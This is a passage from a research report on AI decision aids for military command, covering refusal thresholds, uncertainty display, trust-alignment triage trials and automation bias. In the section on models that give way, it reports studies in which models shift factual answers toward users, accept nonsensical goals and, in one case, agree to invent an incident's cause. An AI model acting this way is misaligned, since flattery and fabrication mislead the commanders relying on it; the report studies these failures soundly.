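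Participants considered a system's answers no more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people don't automatically see refusals as a sign of careful judgement. The participants were right about these systems, since half the answers were false whether or not the system sometimes refused. A model that declined only the questions it was most likely to get wrong would be more accurate on the rest, and people who used it for a few weeks might notice.

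Nahar and colleagues advise against lowering a model's standard for answering just because people want definite information. The standard should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. A commander can reasonably decide how heavily to weigh that harm in her own operation, but her discomfort with an open question shouldn't count towards it.

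Users may not hold back on their own when they are unsure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 314 people were given six difficult questions about films and could decline to answer any of them. Having the option to consult an AI tool nearly eliminated their willingness to decline. Film trivia is very different from command, but an officer with access to a model may likewise feel that every question has an answer.

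A model can usually do better than a bare refusal. A model that can't estimate the depth of a ford can still report the last survey and how soon engineers could measure the depth. Nahar and colleagues used fixed wording and did not test partial answers like this, so their results probably overstate how much people would dislike a well-designed refusal.

### Advice to wait

Advice to wait differs from a refusal because a better answer may follow. Its value can depend partly on the commander's attitude. For example, scouts might be able to establish whether the plan with a chance of success between 0.4 and 0.8 has a true chance of 0.4 or 0.8. If it is 0.8, the commander will use that plan, and if it is 0.4, she will fall back on the plan with a 0.55 chance.

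| Weight on the worst case | Value of acting now | Value of scouting first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.075 |

The value of scouting first is 0.55 times the weight on the worst case plus 0.8 times the remaining weight. The commanders with weights of 0.5 and 0.7 would choose different plans today, but both gain the same amount from scouting. If the delay lowers every plan's chance of success by 0.05, those two should wait and the boldest commander should act now. If it lowers them by 0.1, all three should act now. The model can therefore give commanders different advice about waiting without changing any estimate.

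Advice only to "wait" would serve people badly. A commander with a high need for closure may ignore it, while one prone to decision inertia may keep waiting after the scouts have returned. Useful advice would include the missing fact, when it should arrive, which result would change the plan, and what to do if nothing has come by then. For example, the model could recommend holding until 14:20, then using the northern route unless the scouts report armour. This gives the commander a definite instruction even though the armour's location is still unknown.

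### A firm answer or visible doubt

When a commander prefers firm answers and tends to pass over doubts that could change her decision, views differ on whether the model should mirror her preference or correct for it.

One reason to mirror a decision maker's tolerance for uncertainty is that advice has no effect if she ignores it. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough?*, had Americans read journalism that portrayed brain imaging as either full of uncertainty or close to reading minds. Among readers with high science literacy, trust seemed to depend on whether the writer's uncertainty matched the reader's tolerance for it. The finding was exploratory, but it fits Nahar's study, where closure-seekers gave higher overall ratings to the system that never refused. Human staff officers also learn how their commander likes to hear things. The decision maker is responsible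 for the decision, and close to a deadline a list of doubts may take up time that she needs to act.

Supporters of correction can reply that this evidence concerns trust and satisfaction, and people sometimes trust the wrong adviser. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people put more trust in models that agreed with them and considered those models less biased, although the models made them surer they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. Closure-seekers were also somewhat worse at recognising false answers in Nahar's experiment. If such a commander doesn't look for contradictory reports and her model doesn't show them, her staff may be her only protection. When she is calm, she may even agree that the model should correct her, since the people Keswani and colleagues surveyed especially wanted an AI to correct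 their errors and biases when the stakes were high.

Neither side has strong evidence that its approach improves decisions. The difference in how well people recognised false answers was only 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and nobody has shown that displaying doubt would remove it. The displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested did not make people more accurate.

Correction can also go too far. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which an adviser's best recommendation corrects for what the decision maker already believes. For example, a commander may be 80 per cent sure of a feint when the evidence supports 60 per cent. If she weighs her own view and the AI's equally, the AI can bring her to 60 per cent by reporting 40. But if she trusts the AI completely, she will believe 40 per cent, and once she learns that it shades its figures, she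 can't rely on any of them. The same shading led the cautious medic to send too many patients. The AI should correct a decision maker by drawing attention to a real doubt without exaggerating it.

Many cases don't require a choice between the two approaches, because not every doubt affects the decision. If the second plan's chance lay between 0.6 and 0.8, it would beat 0.55 throughout the range, so the model could recommend it firmly and show the range only on request. If the range were 0.4 to 0.8, the true figure might be low enough to reverse the choice. The model should then show the doubt by default, in a form a closure-seeker can use, such as "take the second plan unless the ford is deeper than a metre".

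An experiment could test whether this default is right. Researchers would measure officers' need for closure and attitudes to risk, then give them simulated operations in which the researchers know the hidden facts. The model's estimates and recommendations would be the same for everyone. In a random half of the operations, officers would see only the recommendation and could ask for the doubts. In the other half, they would also see the doubt most likely to reverse the recommendation. Some recommendations would rest on an early report that later proves false.

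Agreement with the model would be a poor measure of success. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) argues that when several options are defensible, researchers need to distinguish moving toward the AI's advice from deciding better. Here, they could check whether each officer chose the plan that her own measured priorities favour, given the hidden facts. If mirroring is right, closure-seekers should decide faster and at least as well when they see only the recommendation. If correction is right, they should reject more bad recommendations when the display also shows the uncertainty, without rejecting too many good ones.

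Whether to show the model's uncertainty depends on how often its recommendations are good. Suppose officers who see only the recommendation always follow it, while those who also see the uncertainty reject half of the bad recommendations and one in sixteen of the good ones. If 80 of 100 recommendations are good, showing the uncertainty raises the number of good decisions from 80 to 85, provided that officers who reject bad recommendations then choose well. If 95 are good, it lowers the number from 95 to about 92. The two approaches produce equally many good decisions when about 89 per cent of the recommendations are good.

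Researchers would also need to follow the officers for several weeks. A commander who keeps hearing doubts she doesn't want may make better decisions when she consults the model but consult it less often, which a single session wouldn't show.

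## Testing whether people trust an aligned model more

DARPA built its In the Moment program on the idea that people will hand more decisions to a model that decides as they do. Several triage trials have tested this. The first found no link between alignment and trust, and later ones found a link that is probably real but fairly small.

### How a trial works

A participant first answers probes, and the researchers turn her choices into a profile. She then reads how several unnamed decision makers handled similar scenarios. In the fullest version of the trial, one is a model aligned with her profile, another is the baseline model, and a third is a misaligned model that the researchers steered toward the profile least like hers. She rates how much she trusts each one. Then, given two at a time, she must choose which she would let decide in her place.

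Suppose a medic would run through gunfire to reach a casualty. The aligned model would also choose to run, the misaligned model would choose to wait until the shooting stopped, and the baseline model would choose whatever an unsteered language model tends to choose. Participants in the trials that Cohn and colleagues describe saw no profiles, scores or explanations, so the medic would have to notice the resemblance herself.

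Those participants also didn't know whether a decision maker was a person or a machine. This kept their opinions of AI out of the ratings, but they could have thought they were judging a colleague.

The delegation questions come closest to measuring trust in Turek's sense, the willingness to delegate, but they are hypothetical. Cohn and colleagues treat their delegation ratings partly as a measure of behaviour, although participants who say they would delegate don't hand over any real decision, and no patient's treatment depends on their answers.

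### From no link to half of one

The first proper test was the study in which 32 medical professionals worked through written and virtual-reality scenarios and rated models that the researchers had tuned to 14 to 16 target profiles. The analysis accounted for some people's tendency to give everyone high ratings. Closer alignment did not significantly predict trust for either value of life (saving the most people) or quality of life (patients' later functioning).

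A null result from 32 people doesn't rule out a modest link between alignment and trust. If each person had given a single rating, a trial of this size would have had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting the correlation of 0.22 that a later trial found. An 80 per cent chance would have required about 160 people. Several ratings from each person improve the odds, but less than the same number of ratings from different people would.

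Cohn and colleagues changed several things at once in the next study. They used injury-severity scores, fewer probes and a new way of building profiles, and they also showed participants the options each decision maker had rejected. This time, alignment predicted both trust and delegation for value of life, but the results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent.

It is impossible to tell which change was responsible. The injury scores are a good candidate, because participants can trust a model for resembling them only if they can see the resemblance. The scores make it easier to see which choice will save more people, and so to recognise a decision maker who always makes that choice. They help less with quality of life, because a patient's chance of surviving is a poor guide to whether he will walk again.

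### What rescoring does to the evidence

When the researchers then recalculated everyone's profiles with their calibration method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. Cohn and colleagues conclude that calibration can meaningfully improve how people and AI work together.

Rescoring makes a false positive more likely. If alignment had no effect, each statistical test would still have a 5 per cent chance of giving a positive result. Two attributes and two outcomes (trust and delegation) make four tests, so if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. A second scoring method makes eight tests and raises the chance to about 34 per cent. The real figures are lower because the tests use the same people's answers.

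All four tests were positive after rescoring, which would rarely happen by luck alone. Selection is the bigger concern. The team looked for a better scoring method because quality of life had given a disappointing result, and would have had less reason to look if the first scores had given a positive one. Researchers who revise only unwelcome results will tend to get the answer they hoped for, even if each revision is sensible.

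Still, the new method may have uncovered a real effect. Errors in measuring alignment weaken its observed correlation with trust. If the true correlation is 0.3 and only 40 per cent of the variation in alignment scores reflects real differences, the observed correlation will be about 0.3 × √0.4 = 0.19. If a better method raises that share to 80 per cent, it will be about 0.27. The flaws in fixed expert scores are also a good reason to replace them, regardless of the trust results.

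The result for quality of life is therefore best treated as a hypothesis until researchers test it on new participants, with the scoring method fixed in advance.

British trials may provide the data. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes trials in October 2025 at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The attributes included quality of life and "quantity of life". Medics completed scenarios on a desktop computer and in virtual reality, then reviewed the responses of an aligned or misaligned "lead medic" and decided whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The March 2026 announcement gives no results.

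### The trial with military medics

Other researchers in the programme, Summerville, Marti and colleagues, presented a short conference paper in May 2025, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*. Keswani and colleagues credit them with finding a link between trusting an AI and thinking that it decides as you would. A journal article from that October has a similar conclusion in its title, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025).

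People who already trust a model may assume that it decides as they do, so their trust can create the impression of similarity. An alignment score avoids this problem by measuring similarity from choices they made beforehand.

McVay and colleagues used such a score. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. The slides don't explain why the other 11 are missing from the results.

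For single attributes, 63 people gave 189 ratings, or three each, which fits a design with one aligned, one baseline and one misaligned model. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22. For profiles that combined several attributes, 64 people gave 256 ratings and the correlation was 0.23. Both correlations were statistically significant (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001).

The slides are undated, but *Breakout Sessions*, the timetable of the Military Health System Research Symposium, lists a talk by McVay with the same title on 5 August 2026. These results therefore appeared after the papers by Cohn's and Smith's teams, though the researchers may have collected the data much earlier.

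A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance in trust ratings (0.22² = 0.048). Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, and the squared correlation is the share of it that a straight-line prediction from alignment accounts for. The rest comes from other factors, such as how trusting each person is, how they use the rating scale and what they think of particular decisions.

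With this correlation, someone who picked two ratings at random and guessed that the model with the higher alignment score received the higher trust rating would be right about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. This assumes that both measures follow bell curves.

The design probably makes the correlation larger than it would be in actual use, because the researchers chose the most and least aligned profiles. If the models differed only half as much in alignment and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would fall to about 0.11, and alignment would account for just over 1 per cent of the variance.

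### How a weak link can produce a strong preference

The same participants chose the aligned model over the baseline in 85 per cent of forced choices about delegation. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.22, although it sounds like a much stronger result.

A generous medic might rate their trust in the aligned model 4.2 and in the baseline 4.0, while a severe medic might give them 2.2 and 2.0. Both prefer the aligned model, so it would win every forced choice. But the correlation between alignment and trust would be only 0.1, because most of the variation in the four ratings comes from the difference between the medics. A forced choice removes that difference because each medic compares the models with each other.

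The 85 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it comes from the 256 delegation choices in the analysis, people chose the aligned model about 218 times. Even if each person's four choices provided no more information than one, the plausible range would be about 76 to 94 per cent.

It measures which model people prefer, though, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. People also had to choose somebody. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants refused to let an adviser act for them 38 per cent of the time. If medics could refuse every model and did so as often, and otherwise split 85 to 15, they would delegate to the aligned model in only 0.62 × 0.85 = 53 per cent of cases. DARPA's target for the second phase is also 53 per cent, but it concerns the share of decisions that people delegate to AI at all.

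McVay and colleagues also report that higher alignment raised the odds of preferring the aligned model, with an odds ratio of 2.75. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a medic is equally likely to pick either model, her odds of picking the aligned one are 1, and an odds ratio of 2.75 raises them to 2.75. Her probability of picking it rises from 50 per cent to 2.75 ÷ 3.75 = 73 per cent, so she is about one and a half times as likely to pick it, not 2.75 times.

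That increase is for one unit of alignment, but the slides don't define the unit. If the unit is the whole scale from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.3 would raise the probability only from 50 to about 58 per cent. If the unit is one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary difference between models would raise the probability to 73 per cent.

### A personal match or a generally better model

Cohn and colleagues argue that any differences in trust could be attributed to alignment, because everyone saw the same scenarios and the decision makers were anonymous. They overlook the possibility that some decision makers are more popular than others, regardless of alignment.

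Suppose 80 of 100 medics are high on value of life and 20 are low, and all 100 give the model that saves more lives a trust rating of 4 and the other model a 3. The 80 medics give their aligned model a 4 and the other 20 give theirs a 3, so aligned models average 3.8 and misaligned models average 3.2. Alignment appears to raise trust by 0.6 points, although no medic cares whether a model resembles her.

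We can tell the difference by looking at one model at a time. If personal resemblance matters, the medics who are low on value of life should trust the low model more than the other medics do. In the example, both groups give it a 3.

This problem could affect the trial with military medics, because two of its attributes concern whether a medic favours patients from her own unit or patients who are less to blame. For a medic who ignores both, the least aligned model is one that bases treatment on unit or blame. She may distrust it because it breaks the rules of military medicine, and a medic with a different profile might distrust it for the same reason. Results for each attribute, separated by the medics' own profiles, would show how much of the effect depends on a personal match, but the slides combine the attributes.

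A model set to the average medic might also have beaten the baseline in most of the forced choices. Adding such a model to the trial would show whether armies need to measure each medic.

Research on robots suggests that a good default may be enough. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), Bhat, Lyons and colleagues point out that earlier work assumed, without testing, that matching a robot's values to a person's would benefit the team. For *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the same group ran two experiments in which a person and a robot searched a town for threats, site by site. The robot used the person's behaviour to estimate how they weighed their goals.

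In one experiment, the robot began with a good estimate of people's values, and adapting to each person did not seem to improve trust or performance. In the other, it began without one, and adapting led to high trust and made people think the team was performing better, although its objective performance stayed the same. The setting is closer to a patrol than to triage, and the experiments measured goals within a task rather than lasting attributes. If the pattern holds for medics, personal profiles will matter most where there is no sensible default.

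### Agreement and explanations

Smith and colleagues tested whether people trust a decision maker that makes the same choice as they do. In this report's terms, this is decision alignment, which is simpler than a match between profiles. The researchers recruited 263 people with no medical training, 45 through the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk and 218 through Reddit.

Each participant made a choice in four triage scenarios. They then saw a decision maker's choice in a similar scenario with different details. For example, both versions might include a child who would have a better quality of life if treated, but the injury and its cause would differ. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale. Some saw an explanation of the choice, some could reveal one by clicking a button, and some had none.

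Agreement correlated with trust in both groups, at 0.22 for Mechanical Turk and 0.15 for Reddit, which explains about 5 and 2 per cent of the variance. The p-values reported with these correlations only make sense if each participant gave about eight ratings and the calculation treated every rating as though it came from a different person, which exaggerates the certainty. The study's main analysis, an ordinal logistic regression, is a better guide because it allowed for repeated ratings by the same person.

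In that analysis, agreement had an odds ratio of 1.87 (p = 0.02). Someone with a 50 per cent chance of giving at least a certain rating when the decision maker disagreed would have about a 65 per cent chance when it agreed. The data are compatible with an odds ratio from about 1.1 to 3.3. The 1.87 applies only to people whose explanation was behind the button, because the model allows the effect of agreement to differ between conditions. The estimate for people with no explanation is 2.64.

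Part of the effect may come from how the researchers measured trust. Participants rated statements about the decision maker's trustworthiness and about how well it matched their own approach to decisions. Someone who has just seen it make the same choice they did will agree more with the second kind of statement, whether or not they would trust it with a patient.

Smith and colleagues' estimates suggest that explanations affected trust more when the decision maker disagreed with the participant than when it agreed. The coefficients are in log odds, where 0 means no effect and a negative number means less trust. Removing an explanation that was behind a button has a coefficient of −0.45 when the decision maker disagreed and −0.11 when it agreed (−0.45 plus the interaction of 0.34). Smith and colleagues conclude the opposite, that explanations had the greatest effect when the decision maker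 already agreed, and so reinforce trust more than they create it.

| Decision maker's choice | No explanation, compared with one behind a button | No explanation, compared with one on display |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the participant | −0.45 (odds ratio 0.64) | −0.39 (odds ratio 0.68) |
| Agreed with the participant | −0.11 (odds ratio 0.90) | −0.10 (odds ratio 0.90) |

In both comparisons, the lack of an explanation reduced trust about four times as much when participants disagreed with the decision as when they agreed. This makes sense, because a participant who would have treated the other patient has more reason to wonder why the choice was made.

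The study doesn't establish that pattern either. The interactions are not significant (p = 0.36 for no explanation and 0.89 for a displayed explanation), so the differences between rows could easily be due to chance. Even the −0.45 has a p-value of 0.10. The results suggest that agreement raised trust somewhat, but that the study was too imprecise to show when explanations help.

Explanations may have the most effect when the model and the commander disagree. This pattern is untested, but it matters more for command than the one the paper claims, because a staff officer rarely needs to explain a recommendation the commander already favours. If it holds, designers should focus the model's explanations on recommendations the commander disagrees with. A trial with commanders could measure whether this makes them more willing to consider the model's plan.

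### What the trials leave out

Medics using such a system in service will know it is an AI. Smith and colleagues cite conflicting research on how this knowledge affects people. Bigman and Gray found that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine, law, driving and the military. Candrian and Scherer found people more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person, because an AI seems less likely to pursue its own interests. Researchers could tell half the participants in a trial which decision makers are AIs. If the advantage of alignment disappeared in that half, the blinded results would be weak evidence about real use.

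Triage scenarios also omit most of what makes command difficult. A commander works through a staff, and her decisions take hours to play out against an opponent who reacts. The experiment closest to these conditions is in *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025), which presents a method for keeping a language model's plans within set limits. People played the strategy game Risk with three planners, one that followed the player's stated strategy, one that ignored it and one that worked against it. They trusted the first significantly more than either of the others.

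The effect was far larger than in triage. The statistics imply 54 sets of ratings. If so, the type of planner accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in the ranks of the trust ratings. But the players had told the planner what they wanted. A planner that ignores an instruction is doing its job badly, so anyone would trust it less. The experiment supports the modest claim that commanders will want a model to follow their intent. It doesn't test whether they would trust a model more for sharing tendencies they never mentioned. The players were also about 22 years old on average, and their experience of strategy games varied.

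The triage ratings also don't show how trust changes with repeated use, because they are first impressions, sometimes based on only six decisions. After a month, a medic might notice resemblances that she missed at first, or she might stop caring about them because she has learned how good the advice is. *DoubleAgents* (2025) shows what a longer study might involve. Ten people used an AI system for planning and coordination in two sessions on consecutive days, and reported their trust and their comfort with automating the work before the first session and after each one. Two days is still short, and the task has little in common with triage, but researchers could give the same survey to a medical unit over several weeks of exercises.

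The triage participants judged decisions without experiencing the consequences. None of them delegated to a model and then saw a patient die who might have lived. After such a death, alignment could reduce the loss of trust, because a medic who would have made the same choice may blame bad luck. It could also increase the loss if she had come to see the model as an extension of her own judgement. Smith and colleagues call for studies of trust over time, including after errors, and for experiments in military exercises and emergency drills. One exercise could combine the two, since the organisers can plant an error and observe whether medics keep delegating.

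None of these trials matched a model to its user's tolerance for uncertainty. The closest attribute is personal safety, which concerns how much danger a medic accepts, not how she handles missing information. Testing tolerance for uncertainty would also require a format that shows participants the information the model had, what more it requested and when it made its decision. A list of final choices doesn't show whether the model decided after the first report or waited for a fifth.

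Researchers could build two models with identical estimates and priorities, one that decides after two reports and one that waits for five. They would first record how many reports each officer requests in similar exercises, then show the officers a timed log of each model's decisions and ask which model they would let act for them. If officers prefer a model that shares their tolerance for uncertainty, those who request few reports should tend to choose the quick model, and those who request more should tend to choose the slow one. If both groups prefer the slow model, resemblance does not explain the preference.

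## Checking whether the trust is deserved

Medics in the triage trials gave somewhat higher trust ratings to models that decided as they did, but those ratings don't measure whether the advice was good. People tend to find advice convincing when it matches what they already think, even if they are wrong. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion led people to examine its reasoning less closely. If a model makes the same mistakes as its user, the user will be least likely to check it when both are wrong.

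### The cost of shared errors

Suppose a commander and a model each judge whether an enemy position is occupied, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases. If the correlation between their errors is c, the fraction of cases in which both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16c, where 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong.

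| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The model is equally accurate in all three rows, so testing the model alone would not distinguish them. But each disagreement gives the commander a reason to look again. If she always does, and settles three quarters of the disagreements correctly, she will be right in 88 per cent of cases in the first row, 84 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third. In the third row the model adds nothing, but she might well trust it most there because it always agrees with her.

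Matching her priorities needn't link their errors, but copying her expectations about the enemy can, and so can relying on the same faulty report.

### How often people follow wrong advice

A disagreement helps only if the person responds to it well. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject it when it is good. Either error can be deadly. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct output from the ship's combat system. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, the researchers tested for both errors among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all aged 25 or under and had attended university.

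Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which they could accept or ignore. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

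The main results come from the five easier aircraft, where participants could work out the answer from what they saw. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The denominator includes trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The plausible ranges, 4 to 12 and 15 to 21 per cent, do not overlap.

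The under-reliance rates that Kahn and colleagues report are probably misleading. They say cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is about what one would expect if it included every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Because the researchers define following advice as switching to it, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer after the AI confirmed it seems to count as having rejected correct advice. That would explain why cadets "rejected" nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. If the trials were counted this way, the study doesn't show how often people turned down advice that would have corrected them.

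The cadets' resistance to wrong advice may have come from skill at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

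The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, because the experiment didn't compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Cadets and the public gave almost the same ratings on a questionnaire about trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one group followed wrong advice less than half as often as the other. This is a good reason to measure reliance directly when testing an aligned model. The experiment can't predict how commanders would treat such a model, because aircraft recognition has a right answer and nobody had matched the AI to the participants.

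### Models that give way and users who drift

The link between a user's errors and a model's can also develop while they work together. Some models shift their factual answers toward the user's beliefs, as Botas and colleagues found, and some accept faulty instructions. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models business cases in which the manager's orders contained a flaw:

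- One manager wanted a product for the whole world to achieve "broad market adoption", defined as 100 users in the first month.
- Another wanted half the customers who bought bottles to switch to tubes, while bottle sales stayed at 100 per cent.
- A third told the model to invent the cause of an incident to meet a customer's deadline.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged the first goal, while GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted it without question. Gemini and Claude objected to the second order, GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to comply, and DeepSeek accepted it. Only DeepSeek went along with the deception. The researchers used one case of each kind, and developers have since released newer versions of these models, so the results are weak evidence of how current models compare. They show that a model can refuse a plainly unethical order and still accept a goal that makes no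 sense.

The quality of the advice was also hard to judge from its tone. In another part of the study, management experts cleared up the ambiguities in 30 cases. An AI judge's rating of how well the advice kept to the stated constraints then rose from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5, but its ratings of how ready the advice was to carry out barely changed. A manager could therefore receive a plan that looked equally ready to carry out whether or not the model had understood the problem.

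An aligned model should use a commander's judgment that a bridge is worth 300 casualties, but flag the error if her plan needs the same company in two places at once. Builders have to test for both, because a model that learns her priorities may also learn her mistakes.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this habit. In the earlier example, the commander and the model made independent errors. If the model instead switches to her answer in half of their disagreements, both are wrong in 4 + 8 = 12 per cent of cases and they disagree in 16 per cent, the same as if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The commander is right in half of the disagreements, so switching corrects as many errors as it adds, and the model is still right 80 per cent of the time. To detect the problem, testers need to ask the model the same question with and without her opinion.

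People also move toward their models. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 Americans to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and stated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, and its confidence averaged 80 per cent. On their own, participants were right 64 per cent of the time.

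Participants' average confidence moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and was still about 0.3 closer afterwards. Their accuracy didn't change. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link disappeared once they had worked with the AI. A staff could lose the same useful signal if a lieutenant sounds sure only because she has spent the week working with a confident model.

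When the AI acted as an adviser, people whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy were more likely to reject its correct advice and less likely to accept its wrong advice. Li and colleagues suggest that the added confidence made them stick to their own answers. No group worked without the AI, so practice may explain some of the change in confidence. Telling people after each case whether they had been right made this change smaller, and the lasting change was no longer statistically significant.

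### Fitting the model's confidence to the user's

A model can report its confidence accurately on average and still mislead a particular user. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, events to which it gives a 60 per cent chance happen 60 per cent of the time. A sensible person becomes more willing to act as the model's confidence rises and as her own does. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proved that in some situations no decision rule that follows this pattern produces the best decisions, even with a perfectly calibrated model.

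Suppose a commander must decide whether her vehicles can cross a ford. She leans toward either yes or no before seeing the model's estimate, which gives either a 40 or a 60 per cent chance that the ford is passable. The four combinations of estimate and leaning are equally common. The table shows how often the ford is actually passable.

| | Model gives 40% | Model gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Commander leans no | 10% | 70% |
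| Commander leans yes | 70% | 50% |

The model is calibrated, since the columns average 40 and 60 per cent. The commander's leanings are also informative, because the ford is passable more often when she leans yes. Yet when the model's estimate is high and she leans yes, the chance that the ford is passable is only 50 per cent, perhaps because both judgements are based on the same old survey.

If a successful crossing earns 4 points and a failed one loses 6, crossing is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 60 per cent. The best policy is to cross when exactly one of the two forecasts, hers or the model's, is optimistic, which earns 50 points in 100 cases. But it would be very odd to cross when the forecasts disagree and hold back when both are optimistic. The best ordinary rule is to cross unless both are pessimistic, which earns 25 points.

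Human-aligned calibration keeps the model calibrated and removes such reversals. It requires that the event never become less likely when the model's confidence or the user's rises and neither falls. The degree of misalignment is the size of the largest violation, here 70 − 50 = 20 percentage points. One remedy is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the model separately for each level of the user's confidence. When the commander leans yes, the model would report 70 per cent where it used to report 40, and 50 where it used to report 60. She could then cross whenever the model reports more than 60 per cent.

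The method doesn't alter the points for success and failure, which express her preferences. It changes only the reported chance that the ford is passable, and it can move that chance away from her opinion, as it does when both are optimistic. The method is also consistent with giving the same probabilities to everyone who has the same information, because it treats her leaning as evidence and weighs it by how often such leanings have proved right. Because it needs a record of outcomes, it suits fords and injuries better than an enemy's intentions.

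Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and could change their guess after seeing the AI's confidence. When their first guess was not the best, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the worst-aligned group.

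However, the researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards people saw, so the cards themselves may explain part of that gap. In a cleaner comparison, they kept the cards the same and recalibrated the AI, which improved the rate by only about 2 points.

### Whether trust is the right thing to check

Research on calibrated trust compares how much people trust a model with how much they should. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this approach is too narrow for ill-defined decisions. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. A tool recommends the left path on the correct grounds that it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance was not the main problem.

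They argue that following a tool is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience. Measuring calibrated trust also requires a right answer, a stable standard and a fixed set of options, and an ill-defined decision may have none of these. An AI may even change what its user wants, which would change the standard for judging its advice. Benk and Sokol therefore want AI to help people choose how to decide and work out their goals and options, as well as pick an option.

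A serious problem for aligned models is that they may overlook the same options as their users. Suppose a commander asks whether to attack a bridge from the front or the flank. A model that shares her priorities can apply them perfectly to both plans, and she may have good reason to trust it, yet neither of them considers crossing upstream or waiting a day. Triage probes wouldn't reveal this problem, because they present a fixed list of options.

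Benk and Sokol acknowledge that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning behind it. Other researchers hold that trust only needs a better formal definition. Benk and Sokol reply that such definitions assume the goals and options are already known. They don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and they offer no experiment showing that their approach improves decisions.

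Even ill-defined decisions usually involve some facts that people can check. If the tool had been wrong about the distance, the hiker would have had another problem. The argument is a good reason to check whether anyone has considered other options, but a staff still needs to know whether people follow bad advice.

### How much misalignment is acceptable

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* avoids the question of trust by comparing the results expected when users delegate a particular kind of decision to a model with those expected when they make it themselves. Which is better depends on the model's values, accuracy and available actions, and on how uncertain the user is about them.

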